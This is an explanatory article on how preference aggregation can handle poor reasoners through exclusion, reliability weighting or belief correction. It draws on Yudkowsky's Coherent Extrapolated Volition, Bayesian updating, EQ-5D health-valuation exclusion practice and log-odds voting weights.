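# Poor reasoners in preference aggregation: excluding them, counting them for less, or correcting their beliefs

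## What does it mean to discount a poor reasoner's preferences?

Preference aggregation turns many people's preferences into one decision, as in elections, shareholder meetings, planning consultations and cost-benefit studies. Most procedures take preferences as people report them, so a ballot counts once whether the voter studied the question for a month or misread it. A smaller group of procedures, called idealised preference processes, try to identify what people would want if they reasoned better or knew more. These have their roots in moral philosophy. According to a page on the forum LessWrong, their close antecedents include the ideal-advisor theories of John Harsanyi and Peter Railton, on which a person's good is roughly what a fully informed version of that person would want for them, and the "reflective equilibrium" of John Rawls and Nelson Goodman, in which people adjust particular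 judgements and general principles until the two fit.

Some people reason much worse than others. A preference-aggregation process meant to reflect good reasoning has to exclude them, count their preferences for less, or replace their mistaken beliefs and then count their preferences in full. The effect of each option on a person depends on what a preference consists of.

### Belief and value

A preference between uncertain options depends on how likely the person thinks each outcome is (belief) and how much they care about it (value). The orthodox way to combine the two is to multiply each outcome's value by its probability, add the products for each option, and prefer the option with the highest total, called its expected utility (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Decision Theory*, 2015).

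The entry uses the example of going for a walk when it might rain. The walker has beliefs about states of the world, such as rain, and preferences about outcomes, such as getting soaked. Suppose a walker values a dry walk without an umbrella at 10, a walk with an umbrella at 8 and a soaking at 0. Taking the umbrella guarantees 8, while leaving it at home has an expected value of 10 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability of rain, so this walker should take the umbrella whenever *p* exceeds 0.2. A second walker with the same values who thinks the probability of rain is only 0.1 will leave the umbrella at home. A third walker thinks the probability is 0.6 but will also leave it, because he dislikes umbrellas so much that he values a walk with one at only 3. An observer who sees only that the second and third walkers have no umbrellas cannot tell which one thinks rain is unlikely and which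 one dislikes umbrellas.

Observing more of a person's choices would help separate their beliefs from their values. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences over a rich enough set of options obey certain axioms, they determine a unique set of probabilities, and also determine the person's values, except for the zero point and unit of the scale. For example, anyone who would rather stake a prize on heads than on tails presumably thinks heads more likely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* record the objection that these numbers need not match what the person actually believes and desires, although the same note says the best explanation is that they do. A more important limit here is that Savage's result applies only to people whose preferences obey the axioms, one of which rules out preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.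 Many poor reasoners break those axioms, so their choices alone are an unreliable guide to which part of the preference has gone wrong, and finding out will usually require asking them about their beliefs directly.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal for idealising preferences is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The essay argues that a machine far more capable than people should start from what humanity would want on better reflection. It describes this aim but not how to engineer it.

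Yudkowsky's "Coherent Extrapolated Volition" uses a simple example to separate belief from value. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his "volition", because Fred wanted the diamond and chose box A only because he was wrong about where it was. Giving him box A would fulfil his literal request but disappoint him.

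Real questions are harder than this, so the essay lists four directions in which to extrapolate a person. "Knew more" means supplying missing facts, as with the diamond. "Thought faster" means reasoning better from the same facts. For example, someone who plans to fetch a banana with an elaborate rig of ropes and sticks would find and prefer a simpler method after another week's thought. "Were more the people we wished we were" changes desires themselves. Fred wants to kill Steve, but he sincerely believes that hatred never justifies killing and would be horrified at himself if his hatred faded, so Yudkowsky leaves the killing out of Fred's volition. "Grown up farther together" is included because people form their views in contact with others. The first two directions mostly correct beliefs and the reasoning behind plans, but the third changes values and so goes beyond belief correction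 as defined below.

Extrapolation of this kind can go wrong or give no clear answer, and Yudkowsky introduced three quantities to track that, which he called ad hoc:

- **Spread** is unpredictability. If there is a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow and nothing available settles it, the volition has spread.
- **Muddle** is self-contradiction, as when someone would not want the banana on getting it and would complain on not getting it.
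- **Distance** is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person as they are now. At short distance they would readily agree. At medium distance they would need long education and argument first, and at long distance they would find the wish incomprehensible.

These quantities already work as a discount. The machine is to act where many extrapolated volitions agree strongly, with little muddle or spread, and without strong opposition. Muddled opposition weakens an agreement less than clear opposition does, so a weak, muddled preference among 60% of humanity might fail against a strong, clear one among 10%. Spread, muddle and distance also discount a call to act more steeply than a call to stop. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% probability that our remote future selves will prize cheesecake for reasons nobody alive can follow. That is a poor reason to fill people's lives with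 cheesecake but a decent reason to stop anyone from destroying it. If the whole picture is too chaotic, the machine is to halt instead of guessing.

The discount falls mostly on a particular wish about a particular question, after extrapolation, rather than on bad reasoners as such. Fred loses nothing for being wrong about the box, because once the process supplies the fact, his wish for box B is clear and a short distance from his present self. Yudkowsky expects such corrections to bring people's wishes closer together, because many disagreements rest on different guesses about facts. Fred's wish becomes muddled only if he flatly refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, refuses to discuss what should happen if he is wrong, and would still be indignant to find box A empty. An excellent reasoner who is torn between two ways of life might have wishes with a lot of spread.

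Yudkowsky also considered weighting people by their wisdom and kindness, but disliked the idea because it "smacks of disenfranchisement". Part of his argument was that programmers who wrote their own definition of wisdom into the machine would be ruling by proxy. He also argued that if even the wisest people alive are not wise enough, the process must extrapolate them too, and then it may as well extrapolate everyone. The essay leaves the details unsettled. In a later passage, he made his own rules about coherence optional because he feared that built-in compromise would make a flawed first design too hard to replace.

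A later statement of the proposal, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, describes extrapolating people "with equal weight", though who should be included remains in dispute. It discusses a textbook case of irrationality, a person who prefers onions to pineapple on a pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. One could give this person whatever they pick when offered all three, the topping they would enjoy most, or what they would ask for after learning that their preferences are circular. Arbital lists refusing to deal with them because they lack a coherent set of values as an unhelpful response. As a fallback in case the first result is horrifying, the page describes excluding the parts of people that would disregard everyone else's welfare if they had unchecked power, but this exclusion isn't based on poor reasoning.

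### Updating on evidence

Calling a belief mistaken, or a person a poor reasoner, requires a standard of good reasoning. The usual standard for uncertain matters is Bayesian updating, in which a person holds each belief to a degree between 0 and 1 and revises those degrees by a fixed procedure when new evidence arrives. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes it, the person lowers the degree of belief in every possibility that the evidence rules out to zero, then scales up the rest by a common factor until they sum to 1.

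Take a town beside a river. Before the spring, residents put the probability of a flood at 0.1. Then a gauge upstream shows high water, a reading that is 2.25 times as likely if a flood is coming as if it is not; say it occurs before 45% of floods and in 20% of springs without one. Out of 1,000 springs, 100 bring a flood, and 45 of those show the reading. Of the other 900, 180 show it as well. The reading rules out every spring without it, which leaves 225, and 45 of these end in a flood. The probability is now 45/225, or 0.2. The same sum in one line is

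(0.1 × 2.25) / (0.1 × 2.25 + 0.9 × 1) = 0.2.

One family of arguments for reasoning this way concerns the bets that a person with incoherent beliefs would accept. Someone who is 75% confident that a claim is true and 30% confident that it is false should be willing to pay $75 for a bet that returns $100 if it is true, and $30 for a bet that returns $100 if it is false. Exactly one of the bets will pay out, so the person loses $5 whatever happens. Philosophers have extended this argument to how beliefs should change over time. Others argue from the accuracy of beliefs instead, which avoids basing a rule for belief on the fear of losing money.

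A rationality score is any number meant to measure how well a person reasons, and distance from Bayesian updating is an obvious candidate. But that distance can't be calculated from a person's final belief alone. Suppose a resident ends up believing that the probability of a flood is 0.02. If she began at 0.1 and saw the gauge, she updated badly, because she treated the reading as more than five times as likely in a spring without a flood as in a spring with one. If she began at about 0.009, she updated perfectly. Bayesians disagree about whether anything is wrong with starting at 0.009. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior belief that is internally coherent, while objective Bayesians also require it to be free from bias. Anyone who scores residents by their final beliefs takes a side in this disagreement, perhaps without noticing.

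### Three treatments of one vote

Now five residents of the town vote on a flood barrier that would cost each of them 10 units and prevent all flood damage. A resident gains from the barrier if the probability of a flood times that resident's own flood loss exceeds 10. All five initially put the probability at 0.1, then saw the gauge. A, B and C correctly updated to 0.2. D and E, who happen to own the most exposed houses, mistakenly updated to 0.02.

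| Resident | Belief | Flood loss | Expected loss | Vote | Expected loss at 0.2 | Vote at 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 60 | 12 | For | 12 | For |
| B | 0.2 | 40 | 8 | Against | 8 | Against |
| C | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Against | 6 | Against |
| D | 0.02 | 100 | 2 | Against | 20 | For |
| E | 0.02 | 80 | 1.6 | Against | 16 | For |

Taken at face value, the vote is 1 to 4 against the barrier.

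A **cutoff**, or hard exclusion, gives full weight to anyone whose rationality score is at or above some threshold and no weight to anyone else. If D and E score below the threshold, the vote is 1 to 2, and the barrier still fails.

A **reliability weight**, or graded down-weighting, is a number that rises continuously with the score and multiplies the person's vote. If D and E each have a weight of 0.3, the barrier loses by 1 to 2.6. It would also lose at any other weight between 0 and 1, because shrinking their two votes against it doesn't add any votes in favour.

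**Belief correction** replaces a person's probabilities with better ones, keeps the person's values, and counts the resulting preferences at full weight. At a probability of 0.2, D expects to lose 20 and E expects to lose 16, so both gain from a barrier that costs them 10. The vote becomes 3 to 2 in favour.

The money totals favor the barrier, as the corrected vote does. At a probability of 0.2, the five residents together expect to lose 62 without the barrier, and it costs them 50. Adding losses across people requires a common scale, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that expected utility theory does not supply one by itself. Here the scale comes from measuring every loss in the same units and assuming that a unit matters equally to each resident.

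The numbers are invented, and they favour correction because the mistaken residents are the most exposed. If B also stood to lose 60, the raw vote would be 2 to 3 against, and all three treatments would reverse it: 2 to 1 after exclusion, 2 to 1.6 with the weights, and 4 to 1 after correction. If instead D and E stood to lose only 40 and 30, correction would leave the original result of 1 to 4 in place. The treatments give different results in the main example because nobody left at full weight has stakes like D's and E's. Excluding D and E removes their error about the river, but it also removes the only indication in the vote that two houses are in serious danger.

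### Evidence and claim

D's vote is poor evidence about how likely the flood is, which is a question with a right answer. But the vote is also a demand that D's own interests count, and D has the strongest such claim in town.

Political theorists draw a closely related distinction about what a vote is. *Unveiling the Vote* distinguishes a "preference ideal" of voting from a "judgement ideal", and argues that large elections are unlikely to realise the preference ideal reliably. *Voting and Democracy* finds two common answers in the literature, one of which is that votes express preferences. *The Theoretical Interpretation of Voting* considers six understandings of "preference", rejects that answer, and treats votes as statements about the common interest. If votes are such statements, voters' reliability matters a great deal. *Voting in Search of the Public Good* relies on results in the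 tradition of Condorcet's jury theorem, which show that the majority is extremely likely to pick the better policy if enough people vote their own best judgement and are on average slightly better than chance at picking it.

In actual electorates, some votes express interests and others express judgements about the common good, and the combined result can serve neither. Futility Closet's *Mixed Motives* (2024) summarises an example that the philosopher Jonathan Wolff published in 1994. Policy A is in the interest of a minority, which the figures imply is 40% of voters, and all of them vote for it out of self-interest. The other 60% vote for what they judge to be the common good, and a fifth of them mistakenly judge that to be A. Policy A wins with 52%, although it is against the majority's interest and only 20% of the population believe it serves the common good. The scenario is artificial,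 but it shows that a tally cannot be read as a measure of interests or of judgements unless one knows which of the two people were voting on.

A cutoff discards both the evidence a person's preferences provide and the person's claim to have those preferences counted. A reliability weight reduces both by the same factor, though only the evidence was unreliable. People have no grounds to complain about this if the question is purely factual and they have no stake in it, such as what the river will do. But if their own houses are at issue, the weight takes away part of their say over their own losses.

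Belief correction leaves a person's claim at full weight, but it needs a source for the better probability, and that source may itself involve weighting. Suppose the town has no expert and must pool the residents' own beliefs. The plain average of the five probabilities is 0.128. At that figure D and E gain from the barrier but A no longer does, so it fails by 2 to 3. Giving D's and E's beliefs a weight of 0.3 raises the average to 0.17, which is just enough for A to gain again, and the barrier passes by 3 to 2. When the same weight of 0.3 was applied to votes instead, the barrier lost by a wide margin. A designer therefore has to decide where in the procedure to apply a weight as well as how large to make it.

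### What to ask of each treatment

Fairness is one of three tests for comparing these treatments. D and E will pay for the barrier or suffer the flood like everybody else, so excluding them or giving them a low weight leaves them with less say than their neighbours over a shared burden. D could object to correction for a different reason, because D voted no and the process recorded a yes.

Strategic reporting is another problem. A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a result they like better by misreporting, and each treatment gives people something new to misreport. A resident might rehearse for the rationality test. D, who still thinks floods are rare, might understate the loss from a flood because the process will multiply it by someone else's probability.

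The last test is whether the outcome depends on how irrationality is measured. The example stipulated that D and E had updated badly, but a real process would have to find out who reasons badly. Measures based on updating, past forecasts and consistency of choice could each pick out different people.

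## What happens when people below a cutoff are left out?

Health economists have used cutoffs for more than two decades. Many health systems decide which treatments to fund partly by asking the public how good or bad various states of health would be. Researchers average the answers, often after removing respondents whose answers looked irrational. The averages affect everyone's care, including that of the people removed. In *Social tariffs and democratic choice*, Schneider (2021) therefore treats the averages as tools for collective choice that must meet democratic principles as well as scientific standards.

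### From survey answers to health values

EQ-5D, one of the most widely used health questionnaires, describes health on five dimensions: mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The newer version has five levels for each, from no problems (1) to extreme problems (5), so the code 21121 means slight problems with mobility, slight pain or discomfort, and no other problems. There are 3,125 possible health states. Respondents value a sample of them, and researchers use a statistical model to estimate values for the rest. The resulting list of values is called a value set, or tariff. Full health is 1, being dead is 0, and states worse than being dead are negative.

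The usual task is the time trade-off. The respondent compares ten years in an impaired state with a shorter time in full health, and the interviewer varies the shorter time until the respondent finds the two equally good. Someone indifferent between ten years in state 21121 and eight healthy years values the state at 8/10, or 0.8. For states worse than dead, recent studies add ten healthy years before the ten impaired ones. If a respondent thinks these twenty years are as good as six healthy years, the ten impaired years are worth −4 healthy years, and the state's value is −4/10, or −0.4.

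Two other tasks are common. On a visual analogue scale, people mark each state on a line between the worst and best health they can imagine. In a discrete choice experiment, they repeatedly choose between described options, and researchers use a model to infer how much each feature matters to respondents.

Some pairs of health states have a logical order. State 31131 involves moderate problems with mobility and moderate pain, so it is worse than 21121 on two dimensions and better on none. A respondent who values 31131 at 0.8 and 21121 at 0.7 has given logically inconsistent answers. But slight mobility problems alone (21111) and slight pain alone (11121) have no such order, and people may rank them either way. Choice experiments use a similar check called a dominance test, in which one option is at least as good as the other on every feature and better on at least one. Anyone who picks the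 worse option fails. Both checks can reveal a contradiction, but not whether the person misread the question, got bored or had something else in mind.

Small changes in these numbers can matter a great deal. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) combines them with length of life to get quality-adjusted life years (QALYs), and compares a treatment's extra cost with the extra QALYs it provides. Raising a patient's health from 0.6 to 0.7 for ten years gains one QALY, so a treatment that does this for £20,000 more than the alternative costs £20,000 per QALY. If the value set put the two health states only 0.05 apart, the same treatment would cost £40,000 per QALY.

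NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026) reports a review of 39 past funding decisions. Switching to a new value set raised the cost per QALY by a median of 59% for medicines that treated conditions other than cancer and did not extend life, and lowered it by a median of 12% for cancer medicines. The old and new sets differ in many ways besides their exclusion rules, so these figures show how sensitive funding decisions are to health values, but they don't isolate the effect of exclusion.

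### Where researchers draw the line

A cutoff that required perfect consistency would remove most people. *Inconsistencies in TTO and VAS values for EQ-5D health states* (2006) reports on a representative sample of 309 Dutch adults who each valued 17 health states using both a visual analogue scale (VAS) and the time trade-off method (TTO). On the VAS, 65% valued at least one state above a logically better one, and on the TTO 89% did. Excluding everyone who was inconsistent on the TTO would have left about 34 people to represent the Dutch population.

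Whether someone fails a zero-tolerance rule depends partly on the length of the questionnaire. Seventeen states form 136 pairs, many of which have a logical order. Someone with a 3% chance of misordering each of 50 such pairs has a 78% chance of misordering at least one, if the errors are independent. The same person would be less likely to fail on a shorter questionnaire.

Researchers have used looser rules, which vary between studies. *Exclusion Criteria in National Health State Valuation Studies* (Engel, Bansback and colleagues, 2016) reviewed 76 analyses from 70 English-language papers and found exclusion rates from 0% to 65%. Common grounds for exclusion were logical inconsistency, valuing fewer than three health states, and giving every state the same value. Researchers often justified their rules by assuming that the excluded respondents had not understood the task, or by citing the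 needs of their statistical model.

The value set for England published in 2018 used a fairly mild exclusion rule. According to *Valuing health‐related quality of life*, the researchers dropped 23 people who gave all ten of their states the same value and 61 who valued the worst possible state no lower than the mildest, leaving 912 of 996. They kept 150 people who had valued more than one state at exactly 0, but treated those zeros as "0 or lower", assuming that these respondents were unwilling to give a value below 0.

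Other countries used different exclusion rules. *In search of a ‘pan-European value set’; application for EQ-5D-3L* reports that Spain, Poland and Portugal excluded people only for "serious" inconsistencies, in which the worse state scored more than 0.5 above the better one. *Estimating an EQ-5D-3L Value Set for Romania Using Time Trade-Off* reports that researchers there removed people whose values rose overall as the states got worse. All of these national rules would keep the respondent who put 31131 at 0.8 and 21121 at 0.7, if the rest of the answers were sensible.

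Engel and colleagues found that the people excluded were more likely to be older, less educated and less healthy. Losing less healthy people is a particular problem in a survey about illness, because they have the most experience of it. In an earlier conference abstract of the review, Engel, Bansback and colleagues (2014) said that excluding inconsistent answers is defensible on grounds of data quality, but makes the values less representative if certain groups systematically drop out. *Logical inconsistencies in time trade-off valuation of EQ-5D-5L health states* found that inconsistency also varied with the interviewer and how the interview was conducted, so respondents are not the only source of the problem.

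### How far exclusion moves the values

Devlin, Hansen and Kind (2002), in *Logical inconsistencies in survey respondents' health state valuations*, studied the effect of different cutoffs. They used a 1999 postal survey of randomly chosen adults in New Zealand, which 1,360 people (50%) answered. Respondents valued health states on a visual scale. The researchers counted each person's inconsistent pairs, excluded answers to varying degrees according to that count, and published equations for two value sets based on contrasting approaches. They concluded that no simple exclusion rule would suit every study, and that researchers should test how far their values, and ultimately their QALY estimates, depend on the rule they choose.

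In the Dutch study, a mild cutoff that removed the most inconsistent respondents (13% of the sample for the visual scale and 9% for the time trade-off) did not change the model's coefficients by a statistically significant amount. This is only mildly reassuring, because a study of this size could easily miss the effect of removing so few people. For example, if the 9%, about 28 of 309 people, valued a state 0.2 lower than everyone else did, removing them would raise the state's average value by only 0.018.

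The Dutch data also show that the direction of the effect can depend on the task. Inconsistent respondents tended to give higher values than consistent ones on the visual scale, but lower values on the time trade-off. Dropping them would therefore tend to lower values on the visual scale and raise them on the time trade-off.

Exclusion made more difference in a smaller kind of study, in which people valued written descriptions of Fabry disease, a rare inherited disorder. *Estimation of Health State Utility Values in Fabry Disease* compares seven exclusion rules. The health states stayed in the same logical order under every rule, but their average values changed. Removing respondents who did not rate pain as the least severe state produced the highest averages. Also removing anyone who rushed the survey or gave every state the same value produced the lowest. The order alone isn't enough for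 a funding decision, because the cost per QALY depends on how far apart the values are.

### When exclusion improves the average

There is still a good case for excluding some answers. People who click through a survey without reading it reveal nothing about their preferences, and including them shrinks the measured differences between health states. Suppose attentive respondents value a mild state at 0.9 and a severe one at 0.3, but 30% of the sample gives 0.8 to everything. The averages become 0.87 and 0.45, so the gap falls from 0.6 to 0.42. A treatment that moves patients from the severe state to the mild one would seem to do 30% less good and cost 43% more per QALY.

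*Assessment of health state utilities in dermatology* describes a survey in which 2,001 respondents valued five levels of severity of skin disease. They spent five seconds or less on 21% of the valuations, and 31% of respondents gave all five levels the same value. The researchers set aside 317 "non-traders", people unwilling to give up any of their lifetime for better health, and then applied tests of speed, consistency and informativeness to the other 1,684, which left 525.

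The non-traders seem to account for about half of the people who gave identical values. Some of them may have been careless, but someone who thinks it wrong to trade away any life would give the same answers. The researchers used the non-traders to adjust the final results instead of discarding them, which is a better way to treat answers that could reflect a conviction.

Exclusion brings the average closer to what the whole population would say on reflection only if the remaining people's answers predict what the excluded people would say on reflection better than the excluded people's own answers do. Suppose 20% of a sample is careless. The attentive 80% value a severe state at 0.3, and the careless 20% would value it at 0.4 on reflection, so the right average is 0.32. If the careless answers average 0.8, including them gives 0.40 and excluding them gives 0.30, so exclusion is much more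 accurate. But if the careless answers average 0.45, including them gives 0.33, which is closer to 0.32 than the 0.30 from excluding them.

Let *v* be the average value among attentive people, *c* the average of the careless people's answers, and *u* the average of what the careless people would say on reflection. If the careless people are a fraction *q* of the sample, including them causes an error of *q*(*c* − *u*) and excluding them causes an error of *q*(*v* − *u*). Excluding them causes the smaller error when *v* is closer to *u* than *c* is, but nobody observes *u*. In *The EQ-5D-5L valuation set for England*, Brouwer advised NICE that there is no gold standard for checking a set of health values, because nobody can observe the underlying preferences directly.

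### When a failed test has a sensible explanation

Exclusion does more harm than good if apparently irrational answers are often close to what people really want. Lancsar and Louviere (2006) argued in *Deleting ‘irrational’ responses from discrete choice experiments* that such answers may be common. Some researchers had deleted responses from people who failed to prefer more of a good thing, or who had lexicographic preferences, meaning that they chose based on one feature regardless of the others. Lancsar and Louviere argued that researchers may label answers irrational when they are not, but did not claim that every answer is rational.

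A patient who always picks the treatment with the lowest risk of death may care about that risk far more than anything else on offer. Deleting the patient's answers would then remove a strong, valid preference. Deletion also reduces statistical power, and it can bias the sample if the people deleted want different things from those who remain. Cutting a sample from 1,684 to 525, as in the skin-disease survey, would widen the margins of error by about 79% if the remaining answers were as noisy as before, though removing the noisiest answers would offset some of that increase.

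Lancsar and Louviere also pointed out that random utility theory, on which choice experiments rest, may be able to cope with such answers. In this theory, an option's appeal has a systematic part that depends on its features and a random part that varies from choice to choice. In the common logit version, the probability of choosing A over B is

1 / (1 + e^(−(*V*_A − *V*_B))),

where *V* is the systematic part. If a dominated option is worse by 2 units, people will still choose it about 12% of the time. Healthcare Economist's *Respondent selection of dominated choices in discrete choice experiments* cites a 2019 estimate that 10–20% of people pick dominated options, so a single failure is weak evidence that someone can't do the task. The simplest models do assume that everyone's choices are equally noisy, though. If a large share of the sample picks at random, the estimated importance of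 every feature shrinks, much as the flat answers shrank the gap between mild and severe states.

Ryan, Watson and Entwistle (2009), in *Rationalising the 'irrational'*, had participants think aloud during a choice experiment and compared what they said with their results on standard tests of rationality. The tests classed some people as irrational even though their spoken reasoning was sensible. Some who seemed to prefer less of a good thing had inferred information that was not in the question. Others seemed to be ignoring most of the features to make the task easier, but in fact valued one feature very highly.

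Some participants, for instance, assumed that a more expensive medical test was higher quality. The experiment treated cost as purely a drawback, so choosing the expensive test looked like a mistake. These people chose it because of a belief that is reasonable outside the experiment, not because they had an unusual liking for high prices. A cutoff would discard their values because of this belief. The study is good evidence that tests of reasoning can wrongly fail people, although it can't show how often this happens in a large online survey where many people answer in five seconds.

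A more recent experiment told people about their apparent mistake. Healthcare Economist summarises a 2026 paper by Genie and colleagues in which respondents could choose no device or a medical device that carried risks and had no benefit. In the training task, 54% chose a device. The researchers then told a randomly selected group of 170 that the device would not improve their daily activities and could cause complications or death, and 121 of them (71%) kept their choice. The feedback raised the average predicted probability of choosing no device in later choices from 0.096 to 0.180.

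It is hard to believe that 54% of the sample could not understand the question. Healthcare Economist suggests that people with a strong prior belief in devices may have assumed benefits that the description left out. If so, excluding everyone who failed could remove the people who most wanted that kind of treatment. Others who failed may have been inattentive, and the feedback does not separate the two groups.

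### Current practice

Unlike some earlier studies, the most prominent recent study does not exclude people for inconsistency. Its design was partly a response to criticism of the 2018 value set for England, which NICE declined to use because of concerns about the data and the modelling. Van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues (2020), in *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England*, replied that many of the criticisms were misleading or irrelevant. Brouwer argued that much of the English data would have failed the newer quality rules, but that this did not prove the final values wrong. He still advised NICE to commission a new study because the doubts would persist.

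Brouwer also reported that the team behind the 2018 set had wanted to publish several alternative models, but their steering group told them to publish only one, to avoid uncertainty and "gaming by potential users". This made it harder for outsiders to run the kind of sensitivity check that Devlin and colleagues had recommended for exclusions.

Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023) set out the new design in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L, a Generic Measure of Health-Related Quality of Life*. They planned to measure inconsistencies but not to exclude responses because of them, and noted that small and large inconsistencies should not count equally. They put more effort into preventing bad answers, with practice tasks and weekly checks on interviewers. If 40% or more of an interviewer's interviews broke the protocol, the team would drop that interviewer's data and retrain the interviewer.

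Interviewers also showed respondents the ranking of health states implied by their answers and asked which ones they would now reconsider. The analysis left those values out. Rowen, Mukuria and Nathan (2026) report in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L* that the team followed this procedure in 1,200 interviews. In April 2026, NICE proposed adopting the resulting value set. The title of a later paper, *EQ-5D population norms for England*, refers to the "former" NICE method, which suggests that the switch has happened.

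This procedure removes answers instead of people. Someone who assigns values to ten states and withdraws two still contributes the other eight, and researchers don't have to guess which answer was a mistake. It is also a modest form of idealisation, at what Yudkowsky would call a short distance, because respondents recognise the problem as soon as they see it. But it doesn't replace the withdrawn answers with better ones, and respondents can keep a contradictory ranking if they are content with it.

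Other studies still use cutoffs. A 2026 study of Parkinson's disease, *Burden and disutility of sleep disturbance and early morning OFF symptoms*, excluded respondents who finished the main tasks in under 240 seconds or put the worst description of health above the best. The researchers then recruited replacements. This restores the sample size, but if people who fail these checks have different preferences from those who pass, the result still underrepresents them.

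According to Healthcare Economist, researchers still exclude people who fail dominance tests from many choice experiments. It recommends justifying any exclusion carefully. It also warns that a label such as "no treatment" can lead people to infer benefits or harms that the question does not mention. Genie and colleagues would rather train respondents before the experiment than correct them partway through, because respondents could take a correction as a hint about which answer the researchers want.

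## When should a less reliable person count for less, and by how much?

A cutoff treats two nearly identical people very differently if one scores just above the line and the other just below it. Weighting people by reliability avoids that jump, but the designer has to decide how steeply the weight falls as reliability drops. When a group is answering a yes-or-no question that has a right answer, probability theory gives the best weights exactly. But those weights rest on assumptions that often fail, and they don't carry over to votes that express people's own interests.

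### The best weights for a factual question

Suppose that yes and no are equally likely to be right before anyone votes. Each voter has a known probability *p* of being right, whichever answer is correct, and voters make their mistakes independently. After the vote, the better answer is the one that would make these votes more likely. If yes is right, each yes vote had probability *p* and each no vote had probability 1 − *p*. If no is right, each yes vote had probability 1 − *p* and each no vote had probability *p*.

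Dividing the first likelihood by the second gives the odds that yes is right. These are the product of *p*/(1 − *p*) across the yes voters, divided by the same product across the no voters. The group should answer yes if the result is above 1. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so the best rule is a weighted vote in which each person's weight is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

*Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations* (Nitzan and Paroush, 1982) and *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies* (Shapley and Grofman, 1984) both present this result. If one answer is more likely from the start, the group should require a larger weighted majority to choose the other, but each person's weight stays the same.

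With natural logarithms, someone who is right 80% of the time has a weight of 1.39. At 65% the weight is 0.62, and at 55% it is 0.20, about a seventh of the weight at 80%. The weight reaches zero only at 50%, as *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) also notes. Someone who is right half the time is equally likely to cast a given vote whichever answer is correct, so the vote carries no information.

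The weight is negative for anyone who is right less than 50% of the time. Someone who is right only 20% of the time has a weight of −1.39 and is as useful as someone who is right 80% of the time, provided the group does the opposite of what they say. *On the probability of the Condorcet Jury Theorem* (2021) warns that this amounts to reversing a person's vote, which can cause problems in real life. People who knew their weight was negative might also vote against their own judgement. If the designer rules out negative weights, the best weight for anyone below 50% is zero. The theory therefore supports a cutoff at 50%, but not a higher one.

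### What a higher cutoff costs

Suppose one voter is right 80% of the time and four others are each right 65% of the time. With equal votes, the majority is right 81.1% of the time. Excluding voters below 70% leaves only the best voter, so the group is right 80% of the time. If votes are weighted by each voter's log-odds of being right, the group is right 82.4% of the time.

The best voter's weight of 1.39 is more than two of the others have together, but less than the 2.48 that all four have. Under the log-odds rule, the best voter therefore prevails unless all four disagree. That happens in about 5% of votes, and the four are right in three-quarters of those. The cutoff does worst because it ignores the four even when they all disagree with the best voter. Equal voting errs when three of the weaker voters oppose the best voter and the fourth, because it lets the three win although the other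 side is right 54% of the time.

Weights often don't need to be exact. For example, if each weaker voter has a weight of 1, giving the best voter any weight between 2 and 4 produces the same decision every time. Shapley and Grofman point out that this is normal, since many sets of weights let the same coalitions win. A designer who can rank people by reliability and roughly judge the gaps between them may therefore lose no accuracy by using approximate weights.

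A high cutoff can also do no harm. If the example had only two weaker voters, their combined weight would be 1.24, too little to outweigh the best voter, so excluding them would change no decisions. Shapley and Grofman give a similar case with voters who are right 55%, 60% and 70% of the time, where the best rule is to let the 70% voter decide alone. *Conditions for the optimality of simple majority decisions in pairwise choice situations* sets out exactly when a simple majority of only the most competent members is the best rule. Whether exclusion does any harm depends on how many people fall below the cutoff as well as on how unreliable they are.

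In large groups, weighting votes by reliability often adds little because equal voting is already accurate. In *Endogenous Epistemic Weighting under Heterogeneous Information*, Manfredi (2026) estimates that if 501 voters are right 55% of the time on average, an equal vote is right about 98.8% of the time. Manfredi finds that weights help most when average reliability is near 50% and individual reliability varies a lot.

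Suppose half of the 501 people are right 60% of the time and the other half 40%. An equal vote is then no better than a coin toss. Weighting each person by their probability of being right raises accuracy to about 81%, but excluding everyone below 50% raises it to about 99.9%. Gentle weighting does badly here because it still gives positive weight to people who are usually wrong. A graded weight beats a cutoff only if it falls to zero as a person's accuracy falls to 50%, where their vote carries no information.

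### Voters who make the same mistakes

The log-odds rule treats each vote as separate evidence. If the four weaker voters all read the same newspaper and always vote alike, their votes amount to only one piece of evidence. The rule would still give them a combined weight of 2.48, enough to decide every outcome, so the group would be right only 65% of the time, compared with the 80% it would still achieve with the cutoff.

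Shapley and Grofman suggest dividing voters into blocs whose members' judgements are related and treating each bloc as a single voter with its own reliability. In the example, the newspaper's readers then have a combined weight of 0.62, and the best voter decides the outcome.

When voters' mistakes are related, sometimes no set of weights gives the best decision rule. In another of their examples, one of three voters is certain to be wrong, but nobody knows which, and each of the other two is independently right 90% of the time. Each voter is then right 60% of the time overall. A unanimous vote must be wrong, because it includes the voter who is certain to be wrong. Always following the majority gives the right answer 81% of the time, while following it except when the vote is unanimous, and then choosing the opposite, gives 82%. Real groups rarely work like this, but the example shows that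 a designer may need to know how people's mistakes are related as well as how often each person is right.

### Estimating how reliable people are

Designers rarely know *p*. They might estimate it from answers to test questions, as some expert panels do, but a short test gives only a rough estimate. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that when reliability is only estimated, no rule is best for every possible set of true values. If someone gets every test question right, or every one wrong, putting their observed success rate straight into the log-odds formula gives an infinite weight.

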